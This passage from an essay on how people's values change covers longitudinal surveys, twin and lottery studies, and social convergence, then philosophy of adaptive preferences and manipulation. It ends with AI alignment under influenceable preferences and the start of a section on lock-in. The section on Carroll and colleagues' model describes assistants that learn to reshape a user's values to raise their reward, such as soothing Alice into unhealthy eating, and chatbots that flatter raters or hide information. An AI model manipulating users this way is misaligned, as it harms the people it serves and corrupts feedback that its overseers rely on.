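According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a 2024 study, only two earlier projects had followed adults' values over a large part of their lives. One of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020 about nine of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The table gives two measures of stability over the twelve years. The first compares each person's ranking of the values in 2008 and 2020. The second shows whether the people who cared most about a value in 2008 were still the ones who cared most about it in 2020. On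 both measures, 1 would mean that the order had not changed.

| Generation | Stability of a person's own ranking | Stability of people's order on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Young adults changed most, as one would expect if values settle with age. But a few people had almost reversed their ranking of values by 2020, while others had kept it exactly the same.

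Much of the apparent change behind the second measure's average correlation of 0.44 across everyone must be noise or mood. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) warns that a single correlation between two surveys cannot separate real change from measurement error, but Leijen and colleagues' intermediate surveys help to do so. The average correlation between one survey and the next, only one to three years later, was already as low as 0.53. If that reflected only real change, and the change continued at the same rate, the correlation after six intervals would be 0.53⁶, or about 0.02, far below the actual 0.44.

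To estimate roughly how stable values would look without noise, suppose that noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor R, and that real change multiplies it by s at each interval. Then R × s = 0.53 and R × s⁶ = 0.44, which gives s ≈ 0.96 and R ≈ 0.55. Without noise, the correlation over twelve years would be s⁶, or about 0.8. The intervals were not equal, but the calculation suggests that broad values are much more stable than the raw correlations imply.

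In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two German groups for longer. In the first, they surveyed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. Regard for order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, and concern for other people and the environment rose from 6.19 to 6.41. Differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in the answers. Steady trends over time explained only 2.8 to 5.5 per cent, although the trends differed from person to person. In the second, a representative German sample covering 26 years, people also came to care more about others and about tradition as they aged, and less about success and status.

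These shared trends are evidence that values can change without depending much on the path. If nearly everyone comes to care more about tradition by the age of fifty, whatever they have done before then, Mira can expect to do so too. Differences between individuals' trends could come from their experiences or from their temperaments.

The questionnaires are also too coarse to settle her case. One of them asks how important creativity and helpfulness are. As a musician, Mira could give both the same ratings she would have given as a doctor and still think medicine was a dreary way to spend a life. Stable general values can leave specific ones undetermined, as with Ammann's child who hated all violence.

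### Events that might change values

Parenthood is the standard example of an experience that changes what people care about, and its measured effects on attitudes are uneven. In British panel data, women's attitudes to gender roles became more traditional on average after their first child, and men's did not. The change was concentrated among parents who had held more progressive views beforehand.

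It is hard to tell whether an experience changes people's attitudes or whether people with certain attitudes seek out the experience. *Is ‘Employment during Motherhood’ a ‘Value Changing Experience’?* addresses this by using shifts in the demand for labour, which affect whether a mother has a job but should not depend on her opinions. The results suggest that employment makes mothers less likely to agree that young children suffer when their mothers work. This could be a change in values, but it could equally be a change in belief, since a mother who works can see for herself how her child is doing.

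Migration changes far more of a person's surroundings. *The social values of newly arrived immigrants in Sweden* notes that immigrants' values often lie between those of their old and new countries. But this comparison cannot show how much each immigrant has changed, because people who leave a country may already have differed from their neighbours. According to *The New State That We Are Building*, two studies that followed migrants over time found changes in their values. In one study, however, the values had returned to their original levels two years later.

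According to the same review, vocational training does little to alter fundamental values. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees in which training tended to strengthen values that recruits already held. Aneri might therefore become more conformist in the police partly because she already leans that way. Given this evidence, the reversal in Mira's table looks unusually dramatic, at least as a change in her broadest values, though the evidence is less relevant to her tastes.

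### Twins and lotteries

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' answers to a question correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. The simplest method attributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 40 per cent, of the variation between people to genes, another 10 per cent to shared upbringing, and the remaining half to noise and experiences the twins did not share. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) studied the political attitudes of American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* For the average question, they attributed roughly a third of the variation to genes, a sixth to shared upbringing, and half to unshared experiences and noise.

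People's values could still depend on their path even if genetic differences explained a large share of the variation in those values. Genes may affect values by leading people towards different friends and jobs. And if every child in a country attended the same kind of school, schooling would explain none of the differences in their values, even if another kind of school would have changed every child's values.

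Lotteries provide more direct evidence, because the winners and losers start out alike. In 1969 the United States government drew birth dates to decide which young men to call up first for the Vietnam War. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a study that followed the high-school class of 1965. Men whose birth dates were drawn early became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men whose dates were drawn late. Military service did not explain the difference, and traces of the difference remained in interviews in the 1990s. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) compared Pakistanis who won a visa lottery for the pilgrimage to Mecca with those who lost. Months later, the pilgrims were more likely to believe in equality between ethnic groups and to accept women's education and employment.

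These studies make it hard to claim that a person would have reached the same outlook by any route. Two men who differed only in their birthdays could hold different politics decades later. But the lotteries changed a mixture of values and beliefs. A man who faced the draft had a strong reason to learn about the war, and a pilgrim who met Muslims from many countries had new evidence about them. If the people who weren't selected would have changed their minds on learning the same things, the lotteries only determined who learned them first.

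### Real change and random variation

Noise is an even greater problem over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the cases came up twice in every session.

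When people were given the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced. Some of this is indecision, unless people's moral values can change back and forth within an afternoon.

To look for deeper changes, the researchers used each person's choices in a session to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature. They then tested whether the estimates from different sessions predicted the same choices in 10,000 new cases, correcting for agreement by chance:

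stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two sets of weights agreed on 80 per cent of cases and chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, stability would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Keswani and colleagues combined the two measures to sort people into four groups:

- 147 people gave steady answers and had steady weights. Over time, they tended to rely more on the feature they thought most important.
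- 49 gave steady answers while their weights shifted, and they also came to rely on fewer features.
- 55 changed their answers but kept much the same weights, which looks like wavering over close cases.
- 153 were unsteady on both measures. They may have been rethinking the problem, or answering more or less at random.

This sorting is a sensible first step, but it can't identify real change on its own. The shifts in weights may be noise, since the researchers estimated eight weights from only 60 choices. Steady movement is also ambiguous, because someone who comes to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters or may be tired of judging kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why people changed, and also need to ask for their reasons.

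The distinction matters because the study aimed to help AI systems follow people's moral preferences. One type of model, trained on each person's own choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. An AI system should follow the unsteady group's later choices if those people had reached a better view, but it should probably ignore the change if they were tired.

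### Whether societies are converging

Whole societies offer longer histories, though fewer independent cases. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two trends in the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981. As societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy, people tend to give less weight to tradition and religious authority, and to care less about security and more about self-expression.

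The survey interviews new people each time, so these averages can change even if no individual does, because older people die and younger ones with different values replace them. Countries moving in the same direction can also move further apart. If one country's rating for tolerance rises from 4 to 8 while another's rises from 3 to 4, the gap between them grows from 1 to 4. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed the survey's results for 76 national cultures and found that values concerning tolerance and self-expression had diverged, especially between rich Western countries and the rest.

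MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three explanations for why societies have converged on some values, none of which would give assurance of further agreement. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and other values could easily have spread instead if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may favour liberal values, in which case a different economy might favour others. Or countries may conform to gain trade and avoid war. In 1890, under intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their agreement with other Americans is sincere, but it is weak evidence that the two groups reasoned their way to the same conclusion.

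Historians disagree about how far the abolition of slavery was contingent in this way. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that economic change had undermined the British slave system, which suggests that industrial societies would probably have abandoned slavery eventually. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traced the British campaign to particular people and circumstances, including the crisis over American independence, which gave the British new reasons to prove their virtue. If Brown is right, a peaceful settlement with the colonies might have delayed or prevented the campaign.

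Forethought points out that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so they are not independent cases. Counting them therefore does not settle whether abolition was contingent. On the other hand, Brown's evidence mainly concerns how and when the British campaign began. Enslaved people had resisted long before that campaign, and in any society they would have had reason to oppose slavery. Abolition could have been contingent over a century but still likely over a thousand years, though we cannot rerun history to check.

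MacAskill and Moorhouse add that this source of progress has limits. Oppressed people can protest, strike and persuade, but chickens and future people cannot. Even if societies reliably correct wrongs whose victims can complain, they may not agree about other wrongs.

### Walkers who part over a hundred miles

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that this says little about whether they would agree after long reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk 100 miles, a difference of just one degree in direction will leave them about 1.7 miles apart. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so in this analogy humanity is still within the first ten metres.

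People's present agreement may also depend on their limited power to act on their values. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital, because health serves both aims. If they could shape lives however they liked, the first might work towards lives of constant pleasure with almost no desires, which the second might consider a disaster.

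The example of the walkers illustrates the argument but does not prove it. The walkers separate because they are crossing open ground, where nothing brings them back together. If they were following streams into the same valley, they could get closer as they walked. Whether human values converge depends on whether reflection draws them together in a similar way, and the case for convergence consists of reasons to think that it does.

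One reason, which Yudkowsky also gave, is that better information would remove the many moral disagreements that rest on factual errors. Forethought adds that some people draw faulty conclusions from principles they share, and would correct themselves once someone pointed out the mistake. Advanced AI could help a lot with both. But none of this would lead the musician and the doctor to agree if, as it seems, neither is making a mistake.

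If there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, people whose values develop along different paths might still converge on them. Careful people would then agree about ethics for the same reason that careful surveyors agree about the height of a mountain. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such truths would make convergence more likely, but they doubt that people would act on what they found. People might find the truth alien. Some might believe it without caring, and others might avoid learning it if they expected it to make them give up things they love.

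Without such truths, convergence would have to come from what people have in common. People share a great deal, including pain, affection and the need for food and company. This may be enough for broad agreement, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would not be enough for detailed agreement. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet. They would also have to decide how to reflect, for example how far to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. The objection that the order of learning could affect the result also applies here.

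How damaging this is depends on how much agreement one needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity would reach a future nearly as good as possible, and they believe small differences in values could lose most of what such a future could offer. Someone writing laws for the next fifty years needs much less agreement, and it may be enough that nearly everyone, by any reasonable route, would come to oppose torture and want children to be healthy.

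People whose values never converge might also trade. In Forethought's example, one group wants a future that most people today would recognise as good, and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, leaving both nearly satisfied. Bargaining works less well when two groups want the same resources for rival purposes, such as when each wants all worship to go to its own god. It can also invite threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them to extract concessions from someone who does.

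No existing study can show whether reflection would lead people to agree on values, because nobody has reflected under conditions close to ideal. The changes that psychologists record come from ageing, work, children, persuasion and tiredness, as well as from reflection. The men with unlucky draft numbers might have come to agree with the lucky ones after another thousand years of honest argument, and the Dutch people whose values hardly changed in twelve years might have grown further apart if they had spent those years questioning their values.

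A better experiment could reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could give people the same arguments and experiences in different orders, allow them months to think, and see whether their views converged. Even then, a believer in convergence could attribute lasting disagreement to a lack of time, and a sceptic could question whether agreement came from learning or from months under the same influence.

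## What separates growth from manipulation

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Nobody has lied to him, and he is more content than before, but few people would say he has grown. Anyone who lets her values develop needs a way to tell which changes to accept, and philosophers have found it hard to say what went wrong even in the fox's case.

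### Sour grapes

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against the utilitarian idea that we should judge a society by how far people get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he will never get them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. If everyone's preferences adapted perfectly, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so we couldn't use satisfaction to choose between policies.

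Some adjustment is sensible. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may take up singing and teach herself to care about it. Elster calls this deliberate kind of adjustment character planning, and he doesn't object to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in Elster's work about how the pianist differs from the fox, and rejects all three:

- The fox's change is "purely causal", whereas the pianist brings hers about. But deliberate actions have causes too.
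- The fox's change is unconscious. But so are the processes that make people want food and sleep, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect.
- The pianist's change serves a preference about her preferences. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes and also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If her wish to be obedient wins, she has probably become less her own person.

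Colburn argues that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that he cannot be aware of what explains his preference. If he admitted that he disliked the grapes because they were out of reach, he would have no reason left to think them sour. The pianist can say exactly why she took up singing and still love it. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the preferences each is left with, and argues that only character planning leaves them coherent. The fox's preferences are incoherent because he has turned against these grapes without changing his mind about ripe grapes in general. Coherence seems too weak a test for larger changes, though. Mira the musician and Mira the doctor would both have coherent preferences, and so might a victim of thorough brainwashing.

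Martha Nussbaum judges adaptive preferences more by what people end up wanting. She spoke to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum does not condemn all adaptation, as Terlazzo (2014) explains in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*. A child who longs to fly like a bird will be happier if he gives up the wish. The child and the women have both come to terms with what they could not have, but Nussbaum distinguishes them using a theory of justice that lists what people have a right to expect, which includes an education but not flight.

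Terlazzo objects that this approach can be disrespectful even when nobody uses force. Nussbaum wants governments to offer the goods on her list and let people decline them, so a woman remains free to live by her own convictions. But officials who regard her as damaged whenever she doesn't want a listed good still refuse to take her values seriously. Terlazzo thinks we owe people both the freedom to live by their values and respect for the values themselves, and extends the objection to Serene Khader, who also defines adaptive preferences by what people need to flourish. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader counts a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones.

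Khader's last condition helps because it gives the women some say. If the buses and teachers came and a woman still preferred the old life, an outsider would have much less reason to call her preference adaptive. But we need an account of flourishing to know which conditions are better, since most preferences would change under some conditions. This may not be a serious problem when the goods are as basic as schooling and health, but an account of flourishing doesn't help in Mira's case, because she could flourish in either career.

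### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly convinces its readers to become egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convince her too. The novel might be a sophisticated kind of brainwashing, or it might offer a more compelling vision of life than the one she has. After reading it, she would be sure it was the second, even if it had brainwashed her.

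He gives a similar example in which people spend time in machines that produce bliss and come to regard this as the highest good. The machines change people by strongly rewarding their brains, but travel, good food and falling in love do that too. If an orator convinced you that two and two make five, you could find the error by checking the sum. An idealizing subjectivist has no independent fact about value to check the effects of the novel or the machine against, so she has to look at how the change came about. Five features of that process seem relevant.

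Although we normally let adults decide what happens to them, consenting to a change in values beforehand doesn't make it growth. The altruist could read the novel on a dare, knowing exactly what it would do, and it would still brainwash her. Carlsmith mentions people who would cheerfully agree to look at a whirling pattern that was about to reprogram them. Requiring consent would also rule out legitimate changes. Infants don't consent to the upbringing that gives them many of the values they later live by. A man brought up to despise foreigners might grow fond of them through friendships at work. He would have refused to take part in a scheme to bring about that change, but nobody thinks less of the friendships for doing so.

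Approval afterwards is no better as a test, because any change that makes people approve of it passes automatically. It can also exclude real growth. Anna, who stopped eating meat because she came to believe that animals matter, might be miserable at every family dinner and wish she had never thought about it. Her regret would not show that anyone had manipulated her. Requiring approval both before and after would protect the altruist if she wanted to stay an altruist. But it would still allow a man in despair to take the wall-staring pill, since he would ask for it and then be delighted with it.

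Carlsmith credits the researcher Carl Shulman with another test, which is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, the fact that he convinced you of one thing gives you little reason to believe it. By this test, Mira should distrust both schools, because either would make her love what it taught. The egoist novel may pass, because a novel with a different message might have left its readers unmoved. But people also grow attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and we don't usually consider that manipulation.

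Whether a change can be undone does not reliably separate growth from manipulation, because the ability to undo a change protects only people who might still want to. Suppose the wall-staring pill came with an antidote. The patient would never take it, because he would now think that the rest of his life was going perfectly. Many good changes are also permanent. People who have learned to read cannot look at a word and see only shapes, and parents rarely stop caring about their children.

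It seems more promising to ask whether the person's own reasoning drove the change, which would explain why drugs and hypnosis are suspect. The altruist, though, reasons all the way through the novel, understanding and accepting each argument. We could say that she reasoned badly, but since the book contains no falsehoods or fallacies, our main evidence would be that she became an egoist. Reasoning also plays only a small part in much of what we call growth. Denny would give his money away if he vividly imagined the lives it could save, and many people become kinder after an illness or a bereavement without reasoning their way to it.

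Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests a variation: asking whether the new value would survive if the person learned how she had acquired it. Betty would drop her cause if she realised that she was only trying to impress a friend, so her commitment fails this test. But the altruist knew beforehand what the novel would do to her, and it still worked. A cult member might even hear a full account of the methods used on him and feel grateful to the leaders for their effort.

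The tests are still useful despite these failures. A change that fails four of the five deserves more suspicion than one that fails a single test, much as doctors diagnose an illness from several symptoms that could each have other causes. Someone still has to decide how much each failed test matters. The novel is troubling because it passes most of the tests, at least if the altruist chooses to read it.

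### Ammann on legitimate change

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that people's values can genuinely change. A genuine change may still be a bad one, so she also asks which changes are legitimate. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government gets and uses its power. A legitimate government can still pass foolish laws, and Ammann similarly wants to assess how a person came by a value without first deciding whether the value is good.

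She holds the value constant by describing three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a friend's favourite concert, but he suspects he is missing something and listens to jazz for several weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A video platform shows Finley clip after clip about jazz until Finley becomes obsessed, buys books on it and starts going to concerts.

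Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each of them directs the process, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit any evening. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then took away her ability to choose. Finley falls between them. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the platform chose the videos partly for commercial reasons, and it may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory.

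This account improves on consent and approval because it applies while the change is happening, so it doesn't rely entirely on the person before or after it. It also explains why being able to stop matters more than being able to go back. But someone can lose the wish to stop long before she loses the ability. The conservatory would let Mira leave at any time, but by her second year she might find the idea absurd. If that makes her training illegitimate, so is nearly all education. Otherwise, the altruist's reading is probably legitimate too, because she could close the novel at any page. Ammann could accept this, since on her view the altruist might legitimately become an egoist and still become a worse person.

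The account also seems to rule out some good changes. An alcoholic may ask a clinic to keep her for a month, whatever she says in the second week, so that she cannot stop halfway. The account would also forbid pressing a button that made everybody peaceful overnight, since the people affected would have no part in the process. One can reply that a rule against such buttons would prevent far more harm than good, given who might want to press them. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it is a judgment about risks and doesn't explain what growth is.

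Ammann adds that preventing legitimate change can also be wrong. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that once people state a value precisely, they tend to stop noticing whatever the statement left out. Schools that measure education by grades, for example, may gradually pay less attention to curiosity. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it only suggests hobbies that fit his existing values, he may never find one he would have learned to love.

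### When the helper shapes the person helped

George's assistant needs a goal, and its own behaviour will affect what he wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. Its leading example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant could follow either request and claim to be doing what Alice wants.

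In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfied them more than encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice, who goes on eating badly. She is sincerely happy with the result, but her earlier self would be horrified by it.

The model describes Alice at each moment by a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods as well as her values. If the assistant takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows, she assigns the reward

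R_θ(s, a, s′)

Her state can then change. The model gives the probability of each new situation and each new state as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The functions R_θ are a family, like the functions U_h that represented Mira's path-dependent values, but now the assistant's action, a, helps determine which function comes next. Carroll and colleagues call this setup a dynamic reward Markov decision process. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

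Suppose Alice would rate a week of each kind of treatment as follows.

| | Worried Alice | Soothed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage her to eat well | 5 | −5 |
| Soothe her and order fast food | −10 | 10 |
| Leave her alone | 2 | 4 |

She begins worried. A week of soothing leaves her soothed from then on, and the other two treatments don't change her state. The assistant plans ten weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives it might have, and with these figures, the objectives lead it to treat her in very different ways.

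| Objective | Whose ratings count | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice's in each week | Soothe |
| Final reward | Alice's at the end | Soothe |
| Initial reward | Alice's at the start | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice's in each week, provided the assistant does not alter how she develops | Encourage |
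| Myopic reward | Alice's this week, ignoring later weeks | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Alice the designers choose | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Alice who could come about | Leave her alone |

Under real-time reward, soothing loses 10 points in the first week and gains 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 80. Encouraging her gains 5 points a week, for a total of 50. Over four weeks the two would tie at 20, and over any longer period soothing scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the assistant could achieve without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have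 roughly this real-time reward objective.

Final reward gives the assistant even more freedom, because the soothed Alice also rates the week it spent soothing her, and gives that week a 10. Soothing would be the best plan even if the assistant looked only one week ahead. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can do well in this training by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

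The objective of initial reward protects Alice's first request, but it can still give the assistant a reason to influence her. If she had been soothed when she met the assistant and later began to worry about her heart, the assistant would have soothed her again. The objective can even lead an assistant to change someone's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that served his initial values would persuade him to become one. He would then come to hate being a poet, and the assistant would keep him writing to serve an ambition he no longer had.

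Relying on natural shifts allows for change that would have happened anyway. If Alice's worries would have faded by the sixth week without help, the assistant should go by the soothed ratings from then on. It should not help her stay concerned longer than that, even if she had wanted that help. The constrained objective goes further and forbids any influence on her development. It allows encouragement here only because encouragement happens not to change her. If encouragement made her care more about her health, as one would hope, the assistant would have to stop. A tutor or a therapist could hardly work under that rule, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it permits only inaction.

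An assistant that plans only for this week has no incentive to soothe Alice, because she would hate it while she is still worried. But it also can't learn to avoid misleading headlines, which get clicks today but lose readers' trust later. Under the privileged reward approach, designers must decide which version of Alice's values is right. Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as an example of this approach.

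They propose ParetoUD, which first keeps only the plans that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, it selects a plan that could not be made better for one version without making it worse for another. For Alice, only inaction passes the first step. Encouragement fails because, over ten weeks, the soothed Alice rates it −50 and being left alone 40, although the worried Alice rates it 50 and being left alone 20. Soothing fails because the worried Alice rates it −100, below her 20 for being left alone. No mixture of the treatments passes either.

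This result is absurdly cautious. The soothed Alice vetoes the encouragement, yet she would exist only if the assistant had done what the worried Alice asked it not to do. One could count only the versions of Alice who would exist without the assistant, but that would bring back the main fault of natural shifts, since the assistant would no longer try to help people become better than they would have been by themselves.

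A deeper problem is that the same numbers can describe either treatment or manipulation. Suppose the worried Alice has an eating disorder, the "fast food" is an ordinary dinner with friends, and the soothing is a recognised treatment. Most people would then want the assistant to soothe her. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. They show that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Any objective that depends only on the rewards and the probabilities must give the same answer in both stories, so the assistant would need information that the model leaves out to tell treatment from manipulation.

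Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express a person's wishes about how she changes. This could be partly fixed. If Alice could rate being soothed as well as the week that followed, she might rate deception very low and therapy high. But she might rate the soothing differently after being soothed, and the assistant would again have to decide which rating counted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between doing very little and making difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They remain cautiously hopeful because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

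### Proposals since 2024

Better information would settle Alice's case if she relaxed only because the assistant hid her test results. But if both Alices know the risks, and one would rather enjoy her meals than live three years longer, another test result will not end their disagreement.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that expected utility theory cannot tell us which preferences are acceptable, and that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that it instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. This has some appeal in Alice's case. A good dietitian would not talk a client out of her worries to get better reviews, or hold the client forever to something the client said at their first appointment. The dietitian can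 follow both rules without deciding which version of Alice has the right values.

The rules are still values, and people have to hold them before they can agree on them. Negotiation works best where the parties already have a lot in common. It would also be less reassuring if the assistants had shaped what the negotiators wanted.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call for AI systems that reason about people's values over the long term and adapt as those values evolve. They leave open what correct alignment would then look like. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as a control problem, where the goal is to govern how an AI system affects the development of a person's preferences. Those preferences should remain coherent, grounded in evidence and "bounded against manipulation". The person should endorse them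 on reflection, and the process should leave her with more power to act when the future is uncertain.

Several of these conditions resemble tests already shown to have problems, such as Bovens's coherence and the person's endorsement. A limit on manipulation is also hard to apply until we know what manipulation is. Requiring all the conditions at once is still better than requiring only one, since the wall-staring pill, for example, would leave a person coherent and satisfied but with very little power to act.

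Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Alice may crave chips, plan to lose weight, think of herself as someone who looks after her body, and value health. An assistant that refuses her the chips at her own request is very different from one that gradually weakens her commitment to health. The layers help describe what an influence does, but they don't show which preference should take priority, since Friedman's obedient wife may be wiser in her reluctance to wash the dishes than in her ideals.

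Their review of the psychological evidence adds to the signs that people construct some preferences on the spot, so it is doubtful that an assistant can stay neutral just by asking people what they want. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the two figures describe the same odds. An assistant that asks Alice every week whether she is still worried about her health may therefore be influencing her. Natural shifts, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all compare the assistant's behaviour with doing nothing, and in practice it may be unclear what counts as doing nothing.

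### Whether a test can be neutral

Carlsmith doubts that any procedure for improving people's values can avoid relying on values. Giving people full information may be the most neutral procedure, but to inform a zealot who would rather stay ignorant, we have to assume that he ought to know. Other common requirements rely on values more heavily. For example, philosophers often trust what a person would want when calm, and Carlsmith asks why they don't prefer what the person would want when impassioned. Presumably they think calm people make fewer mistakes, but someone who thinks love or anger can reveal what matters will disagree about which judgments are the mistakes.

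One suggestion is to borrow standards of reasoning from fields where we can check the answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, perhaps we should prefer simple theories of value. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only if there is a truth about value that simple theories could be closer to, and that otherwise a preference for simplicity is just another value.

A test can fairly rely on values if it uses only those that are not in dispute. Mira the musician and Mira the doctor disagree about how to live, but both would object to a school that lied to its applicants or made it hard for students to leave. Mira can therefore ask each school what its training does to people, and ask its graduates whether they would still defend what they love if they were told honestly how they came to love it. The answers could give her a good reason to reject one school. If both do well, she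 will have to choose between them on other grounds.

Shared standards of this kind no longer help when someone rejects them. Elsa's cult may teach that submission is a virtue and that wanting to leave is a sickness, and Elsa may now agree. Outsiders who call this manipulation rely on the value they place on self-direction, much as Nussbaum openly relies on her list. If they believed in moral truths, they could say that a process is good if it leads people towards those truths, but to find out whether the cult's methods do so, they would still have to compare the results with moral judgments they already trust.

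## What should be settled early in a very long future

Elsa's cult can hold her for one lifetime at most. Her children may leave it, and within a few centuries it will probably have split, mellowed or died out. So far, such turnover has limited how long anyone's values could last, good or bad. Some philosophers think technology could end this turnover, and that the values of people alive this century might shape the world for millions of years. Those people would then have to decide what to settle for everyone who comes later and what to leave open.

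### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what is likely to happen instead of by what someone could do. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance. This definition covers cases where people could change things but won't, such as a dictatorship whose soldiers are free to rebel but never will because engineers designed them to dislike rebellion. In global value lock-in, the feature is which values powerful actors hold. They might have adopted any of many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

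Suppose twenty moral outlooks each have a 5 per cent chance of guiding the world in a million years' time. If a war leaves two of them with 49 per cent each, the war was a lock-in event, although nobody can yet say which of the two will win. Human extinction would be another. Lock-in need not be bad on this definition. A society that had thought for centuries and become very unlikely to accept torture again would also qualify, even if it was still willing to listen to arguments. Finnveden and colleagues consider it a drawback that their definition groups such a society with one that rashly imposed its first guess.

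### How the turnover could end

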